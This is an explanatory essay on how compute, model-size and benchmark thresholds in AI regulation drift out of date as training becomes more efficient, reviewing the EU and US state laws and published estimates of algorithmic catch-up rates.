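# How Proxies for AI Capability Go Stale: Training Compute, Chip Performance, Model Size and Benchmark Scores in Regulation

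## What do rules measure in place of dangerous capability, and what makes a threshold stale?

Governments that regulate advanced AI models must first decide which models their rules cover. They worry about dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. No instrument measures this directly, so lawmakers write their rules around a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure and that tends to rise and fall with the danger. Rules and proposals have used four proxies: the computation used to train a model, the speed of the chips that perform it, the model's number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and its test scores. A threshold is the value of a proxy at which legal duties or restrictions begin.

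How well a proxy tracks dangerous capability depends on the methods used to build models at the time. When researchers learn to get the same performance from less computation, or to copy a large model's abilities into a small one, the same number in a statute corresponds to a different level of capability. Drift is this change in the relation between a proxy and dangerous capability. A threshold is stale once drift causes it to miss many dangerous models or capture many harmless ones.

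Most of the law on AI models so far relies on training compute, the number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The two most important thresholds at present are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 25 and 26 zeros, respectively).

### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes the fullest case for training compute as a proxy for risk. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk because malicious users can do more with them and more people come to depend on them.

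These links are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Capability can jump while error falls smoothly. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that during the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article responds that an all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good society's defences are. The imprecision compounds with each link. If each of the three links had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, with independent noise at every step, compute and risk would correlate at only about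 0.5.

The advantages of compute as a measure are mostly practical. A developer can calculate it easily, and can estimate it before training starts because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned in advance. Outsiders can check it too, because a cloud provider knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and start-ups, but that advantage concerns who can bear the paperwork and has little to do with danger.

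Alternatives that measure danger more directly do worse on these points. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, testers struggle to prove that an ability is absent, and a company could pick the tests on which its model looks weak. Risk estimates address the right question, but they rest on very little historical data. Parameters are easy to count, but a developer can greatly change the count by altering the model's architecture or trimming the model after training, without changing much of what it can do.

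Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, and that cruder proxies should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. Regulators in other fields also use simple measures as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant before it orders a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large platforms. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, likewise, crossing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and Heim and Koessler point out that the provider may rebut it.

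When a threshold is used as a filter, wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. Tests will show that the harmless model is safe, and the developer can then drop the precautions, having wasted some effort. But developers have no duty to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the error may never be discovered.

In 2024, Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooks the modest role a threshold can play and misdescribes the laws that already use one. They accepted that more efficient training weakens the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually. Whether an occasionally updated threshold is a good enough filter depends largely on how fast the link weakens.

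### How to estimate training compute

For the language models that dominate the field, a rule of thumb gives the answer to within a modest error:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. After training, the model only processes tokens, so it performs about 2 × parameters operations per token. In mixture-of-experts models, only some of the parameters act on any given token, and only those count.

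Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold and about a third of the American ones. In use, the model performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, or 8 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer. After 45 trillion tokens of use, three times the number in its training data, it has used as much compute as its training did. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, a popular model's compute in use can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. None of the existing legal thresholds counts the operations a model performs in use.

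An auditor who cannot see the model can estimate its training compute by multiplying the speed of each chip by the number of chips and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's top speed, so the auditor has to correct for that.

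There is no agreed standard for which operations to count toward training compute. Published estimates usually cover only pre-training, the first large run on general data. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators do the same. In the models they knew of, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) typically took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and rarely more than 14 percent. Counting it would also mean measuring every variant of a model again. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a step that barely changes the count may make a model considerably more dangerous. Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic chose to include training after the first run.

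Small disputes over how to count training compute matter little. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 50 percent error equals less than four months of growth.

### The thresholds on the books

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models above that threshold had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights (the stored parameters) and share the results of safety tests. The order set this general threshold above any model that existed at the time. Heim and Koessler noted that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the figure remained in use. State legislators drew on the order for their own high thresholds,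 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation argued in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that none of these definitions has a strong technical basis.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat, almost word for word, the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian act. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The three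 laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Rule | Training compute threshold | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | None | Applies since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
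| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Signed October 2023; since revoked |

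Only the European and Californian thresholds bind anyone yet. The European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the date for New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the date for Illinois, whose governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. In the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor start only in January 2028. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would put the same 10^26 threshold into federal law.

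The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds matters less than whether a model below the threshold can still face the stricter rules. The European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines that it may also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still come under the stricter regime. (A far lower figure, 10^23, helps decide whether the Commission regards a model as general-purpose at all, which brings much lighter duties.) The state definitions include no such alternative, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is.

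### Misses, over-capture and the purpose of a threshold

A miss is a model that has the dangerous capability but falls below the threshold. Over-capture is when a model without the capability falls above it. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-capture a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and adds that it blurs a regime meant for exceptional cases.

More efficient training causes a compute threshold to miss dangerous models, but it doesn't cause over-capture. If 10^26 operations once produced a certain capability, better methods now produce more with the same compute, so a competently trained general model above the line is, if anything, more capable than its predecessors there. Over-capture has other causes. The original threshold may have been too cautious, testing may show that models of that size are safer than people feared, or society may get better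 at defending itself. Some developers also waste compute and end up with a mediocre model.

What counts as an error also depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed-danger threshold marks the point where a model could do serious harm, regardless of how many other models could do the same. A frontier threshold marks the most advanced models of the moment, on the theory that new and unexpected dangers appear there first. The same number can serve both purposes when a legislature adopts it. After that, a fixed-danger threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient, while a frontier threshold must rise as the leading developers' training runs grow.

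Lawmakers have not always chosen between regulating a fixed level of danger and tracking the frontier. California's act defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But in its findings, the legislature also writes of tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. If the department follows that instruction faithfully, the threshold will go up, and the models that fall below it will be no less able to help with a weapon than before. The legislators evidently foresaw this, since they acknowledge in one finding in AGORA's copy that models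 behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

The European text also leans towards a frontier threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, and Heim and Koessler take this to mean a moving group of models, not the leaders of 2024. The Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that experts and EU governments had urged a change. On that evidence, 10^25 looks stale as a frontier threshold. But a model that is no longer exceptional may still be dangerous, and counting the models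 above the threshold does not show how many are harmless. People who call a threshold over-inclusive often assume that models are harmless because they are no longer exceptional.

### The arithmetic of drift

To put a speed on the misses, pick a reference capability, a fixed level of performance whose cost one can follow over time. Suppose that training a model to that level takes C0 operations today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor r each year. After t years it is

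C(t) = C0 × r^(−t)

The factor r is the catch-up rate. Setting r^t equal to 10 gives the time for a tenfold fall, t = 1 / log10(r).

| Catch-up rate r (per year) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the slow end, a legislature that revisits its threshold every few years can more or less keep up. At the fast end, even an annual review comes too late, because the compute needed falls sixtyfold before the first one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, r is about 2.5 and the compute needed falls tenfold in two and a half years, though measured rates vary widely with the capability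 and the models that researchers track.

The same formula gives how long a safety margin lasts. If a regulator sets the threshold a factor of m below the compute at which danger begins, the first misses become possible after log(m) / log(r) years. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements in what developers do after pre-training. That buffer lasts about two years at r = 3 and about seven months at r = 60. One can also read the gap between the European and American thresholds as a head start whose length depends entirely on r.

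The formula also shows how quickly the two purposes of a threshold come to require different numbers. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and r is 3, a regulator who set one threshold at 10^26 to mark both the frontier and a fixed level of danger would, two years later, need 1.6 × 10^27 for the frontier and 1.1 × 10^25 for the danger. These numbers differ by a factor of 144, and no single number between them would serve either purpose well.

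The formula assumes that r is constant, but real progress is uneven and jumps when someone publishes a better method. It also assumes that one rate fits every capability, and there is no reason why the compute needed for help with biology should fall at the same pace as the compute needed for programming. C0 is often too high, because the first developer to reach a capability has often overshot it or trained wastefully, so part of the later fall is a correction of that first figure. Finally, r describes what a competent developer can do with the best available methods, so it is suitable for estimating when misses become possible but too pessimistic for estimating how many there are.

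Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall to keep marking the same level of danger. A capability that was dangerous in one year may be tolerable a few years later if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, or if institutions learn to cope. The threshold can then fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

If r were known and steady, a legislature could write the correction into the law by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. At r = 3, efficiency triples each year, so a run of 2 × 10^25 operations two years after the base year would count as 1.8 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against this in 2024. The efficiency gain depends on the measure of performance, nobody had agreed on a measure, and an outsider would need a developer's trade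 secrets to check the result. A count of raw operations is less accurate, but two parties can agree on it.

### Who gains from more efficient training

In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of a falling cost per capability. More developers can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets more capability from its existing budget (the performance effect).

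The access effect is stronger than r alone suggests, because computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips, and they put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million. With r = 3 and that price trend, an equally capable model would cost about $4 million in computing two years later. The threshold would miss that model only because training it takes fewer operations. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^26 operations, but they don't change the capability that this number of operations indicates. Heim and Koessler therefore suspect a misunderstanding in Article 51, which lists increased hardware efficiency alongside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold. Hardware efficiency can be a reason to raise the threshold, to spare small firms and overstretched regulators, but a regulator who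 does so accepts more risk.

Because of the performance effect, a threshold that misses old capabilities can still catch new ones. If a leading developer keeps using 10^26 operations and its methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years it has a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^26. The most capable models are still likely to come from the largest runs, which are above the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* finds this somewhat reassuring, because if the leaders meet a dangerous capability first and behave responsibly, everyone else gets time to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. How much time they get depends on the catch-up rate. At r = 3, a capability that first appears at 10^27 operations falls below a 10^26 threshold about two years later, and the preparation has to be complete by then.

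Developers can also aim to stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because, with the same methods, fewer operations produce a weaker model. That protection weakens as methods improve. A company whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations last year could, at r = 3, build its equal this year with under 7 × 10^25 and have no obligations under the state laws. Heim and Koessler would call this ordinary progress rather than evasion, but a regulator would find it hard to tell the two apart, and the model is equally capable either way.

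Leading developers are probably the least tempted to stay under the threshold, because a company competing to have the best model would give up too much by stopping at 10^26. A follower content with last year's capability can stop there without losing anything it wants, and may be the kind of developer meant by California's finding about models behind the frontier. When the Department of Technology reviews California's definition, it must favour versions that let a developer know before training whether the act will apply. This is fair to developers, but it also makes it easy for them to plan training that stays under the threshold.

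## How fast do the training compute and model size needed for a given capability fall?

Published estimates of the catch-up rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, range from about 2 to 60. Part of this spread is uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different quantities.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two rates of algorithmic progress. The catch-up rate describes how soon anyone can use less compute to reach a capability that some developer has already reached. The frontier rate describes how much sooner better methods bring capabilities that nobody has reached yet. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the capability is attainable, can often read how the leader did it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model.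 A regulator worried about missing dangerous models below the threshold needs the catch-up rate, since such a model is equally dangerous whether its developer invented the methods or borrowed them.

### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They fitted a statistical model to each system's parameter count, training data size and date to estimate how much less compute later systems needed for the same loss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a catch-up rate of about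 2.7, which most people round to 3.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, puts the fall at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. It attributes this range to a 2024 study. The range looks like the interval quoted above in different units, since halving times of 14.3 and 4.5 months correspond to factors of 1.8 and 6.4 a year. The two figures should probably count as one estimate.

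Ho works at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, and has since become one of the result's more severe critics. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay Ho published in February 2026, points out that the 2024 model assumed methods improve only with time, so it treated every laboratory as equally skilled at any given date. Some laboratories have better methods and data than others, and if they also tend to use more compute, the analysis cannot cleanly separate the effects of compute and skill. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Adding newer data left the central estimate at 3 times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

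The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training. Developers have since made large gains from work done after pre-training, and anyone writing a law for finished models has to account for those gains too. The figure of 3 is best read as a historical rate for pre-training alone, measured on text prediction.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss still distinguishes better models from worse ones as models improve, but it measures how well a model predicts text, which is not what worries people. Test scores are closer to what people care about, but the best models score near the top of a test within a year or two. Older models score near zero on its replacement, so no single test spans enough years to show a trend.

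Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining tests together. They give each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests and so fix how much harder one is than the other. To make this work, the researchers kept only models with scores on at least four tests.

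The scale's zero and unit come from WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, whose difficulty is set to 0 and slope to 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent for the two models. That gap alone would hardly show how different they are, so the rest of the information comes from harder tests.

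Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A single number simplifies, but the index predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. This is some evidence that it captures more than skill at tests.

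To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. On this scale, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with unchanged methods would have taken roughly 500 times the compute.

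Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This is the paper's main result, but it is fragile because the slope k was estimated from only twelve models and differs between the three model families. The first Llama family implies a yearly fall by a factor of 5, Llama 2 by a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 by a factor of 20. Including their confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Tracking the most efficient models at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

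Other ways of fitting the same data give both lower and higher figures. Estimating k from all models with known compute together, instead of family by family, gives about 3. The researchers suspect that this understates progress, because better methods arrived alongside larger training runs and the estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to the extra compute. A single regression on compute and release date gives about 20.

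### The compute needed at a fixed capability

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method that needs no assumption about k. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and then looked for later models in the same band that needed less compute than any before them. A line through these record-setters gives the yearly fall. They did this for ten overlapping bands, each with 6 to 12 models. From the slowest fall to the fastest, the results were:

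| Yearly fall in training compute | Capability bands with that result |
|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0–2.3 and 2.1–2.4 |
| 3× | 0.9–1.2 |
| 5× | 0.8–1.1 |
| 10× | 1.4–1.7 and 1.9–2.2 |
| 20× | 1.8–2.1 |
| 40× | 1.7–2.0 |
| 300× | 1.3–1.6 |
| 400× | 1.2–1.5 |

The median is 10. The individual rows deserve little trust, because moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 cuts the answer from 300 to 10, even though the two bands mostly overlap. The researchers call the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix. As an example of how it can go wrong, they note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one-month drop over a year would mean that compute needs fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

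Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the direct method deserved more prominence than an appendix, because it uses more models than the twelve that determine k. Scher applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, using compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher took every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier one and fitted a line through them.

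The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher judged to have better data was 57-fold, rounded to sixty in the title. That average depends heavily on one level, 45 points, where the fitted rate is about 30,000-fold a year, from a line that spans less than seven months. Removing that level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25, and removing the next steepest, at 25 points, lowers it to about 17. The median hardly depends on which levels are included, so it is the better summary of these data.

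The 45-point line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. A critic in the comments on the post objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, are well-known cases of developers using extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic argued that catching up with these models is different from catching up with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that a single average describes neither. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44 and a median that was still 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result.

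Errors in the compute figures are a harder problem, because the method looks for the lowest compute at each level and so tends to select models with underestimated compute. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of around 200 times a year, until Scher found mistakes in the database for a couple of models. Removing a single model can also change the rate greatly. Only three models determine the rate at the 10-point level, and it ranges from 1.2 to ten million times a year depending on which one is left out.

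As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and did better on the tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall fortyfold in a year. But the newer model, unlike the older one, is trained after pre-training to reason at length before it answers. When Scher compared versions without this later training, their abilities were very close, so the saving in pre-training compute looks real and the extra performance seems to come from the later training. The newer model also costs more to run, because its answers are much longer.

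After weighing other evidence, Scher settled on an expected rate of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentyfold fall. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold fall, but warned that this measure exaggerates real catch-up because newer models are better prepared for the tests. Scoring the two forecasts fairly requires the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its component tests to change. Although Scher and the critic disagreed fairly sharply about method, their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two, and both were well above a threefold fall.

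### Estimates from 2026

Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI reviews this literature and gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, counting all training, including post-training. Ho warns that this guess might change from day to day. The case for fast progress rests mainly on the agreement between several flawed methods, which all give a factor of several a year, rather than on any one estimate. Ho also makes a simple comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

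Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development later, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The range comes from the 2024 paper, Ho's essay and Scher's post, not from a new measurement. Barnett explains what such rates do to a compute threshold that prohibits large training runs. First the threshold must come down, because dangerous models can be trained with less compute than it prohibits. Then the clusters of chips that can train such a model become too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

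Tadepalli's October 2026 paper gives a much lower central rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, so the paper mainly needs a rate for how fast the computing required to run models falls. Its main input is an estimate that the computing needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls about 3.2 times a year. Tadepalli pools this with the 2024 estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and an estimate that counts only improvements equally useful at every scale. The pool leaves out the common capability scale and Scher's figures. Tadepalli's estimate is the newest here, but it is not a strong reason to lower the catch-up rate for training.

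Reports that estimates agree on about a threefold fall per year also need careful reading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three figures, equivalent to halving times of 8 months (Epoch AI's figure for training), 6 months (a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 7½ months (based on the prices of using open models). The compute needed to train a model and the price of running it could easily fall at different speeds.

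### Why one rate may not fit small and large models

All these estimates describe progress as a single multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Removing most of them raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they studied gave a gain of 7.9 times over an older design, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. All of these gains were far smaller than the 22,000 times that the 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

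They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. The larger is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a figure of about 77 times. The other change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 had favoured model size too heavily, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022.

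Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9 percent a year.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models, and Ho notes that the compute levels extend about five orders of magnitude beyond those tested. The experiments also provide little evidence about better training data or post-training, where much recent progress has probably happened. But if the pattern holds even roughly, it changes what a catch-up rate means.

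The measured rate then depends on the starting point. Compared with an LSTM, methods seem to improve every year, because each larger run gains more from the same switch to Transformers. Neither change brings any further gain over a Transformer already trained by the corrected rule. Any model that reached a dangerous capability in 2025 already had both changes, so developers trying to match it cannot save compute by adopting them. The historical factor of 3 may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly others will catch up with today's models. It could be too high or too low, depending on what has replaced those two changes.

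Better data is a likely explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better training data, but concedes that the post does not give very detailed evidence. Ho finds the idea persuasive, partly because such large gains from algorithms alone are hard to believe. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose 10 times a year, the later model's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Ho doubts that either explanation accounts for the whole gain.

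Scale dependence would also affect who benefits from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the improvements which help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and confirm. That favours the leading laboratories, at least until others learn their methods. For thresholds, scale dependence suggests that the compute needed for an advanced capability may fall faster than that needed for a modest one.

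The capability-scale data do not settle whether the rate of decline depends on scale. In the table of capability bands, the compute needed falls slowest for the two most capable bands, the opposite of what one would expect. Ho and colleagues also measured how much capability rose each year among models trained with similar amounts of compute. Around 4 × 10^26 operations it rose by 1.2 units a year, well above the median of 0.4, but each of those figures is based on only three models, and the rise was even faster around 10^23. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test for scale dependence.

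### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to combine better methods and bigger training runs in one number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and investment about 2.5 times, for a combined factor of roughly 4, and better algorithms account for the rest. The paper calls this estimate conservative. It also mentions a sixfold rate for algorithms, which would bring the total closer to 24 times a year.

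Saying that a 2025 model has a thousand times the effective compute of a 2020 model means that developers using 2020 methods could have matched the 2025 model with a thousand times the compute of the 2020 model. No one tried this, and Scher points out that if someone had, we would now be measuring catch-up instead. Researchers estimate the result by training small models with old methods and extrapolating to larger ones. Scale dependence can make these estimates wrong, because the multiplier at small scale can differ greatly from the multiplier at large scale.

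Suppose a law set a threshold of 10^27 operations of effective compute. Three years after the base year, a training run of 10^25 operations would count as 2.7 × 10^26 if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, and as 10^28 if it grew 10-fold. Whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on which estimate the regulator adopted. The case for Heim and Koessler's advice against writing effective compute into rules is, if anything, stronger now than in 2024, because the estimates have spread further apart.

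### What accounts for the disagreement

| Estimate | Evidence | What is held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Text-prediction loss | 3× | 2–6×, later 1.5–64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | Text-prediction loss | About 2× | None |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Leading models; slope from 12 Llama models | Common capability scale | 6× | 1–50× |
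| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Ten capability bands | Common capability scale | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| Scher | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | Average score on ten tests | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | General capability | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, mainly of running costs | Mixed | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

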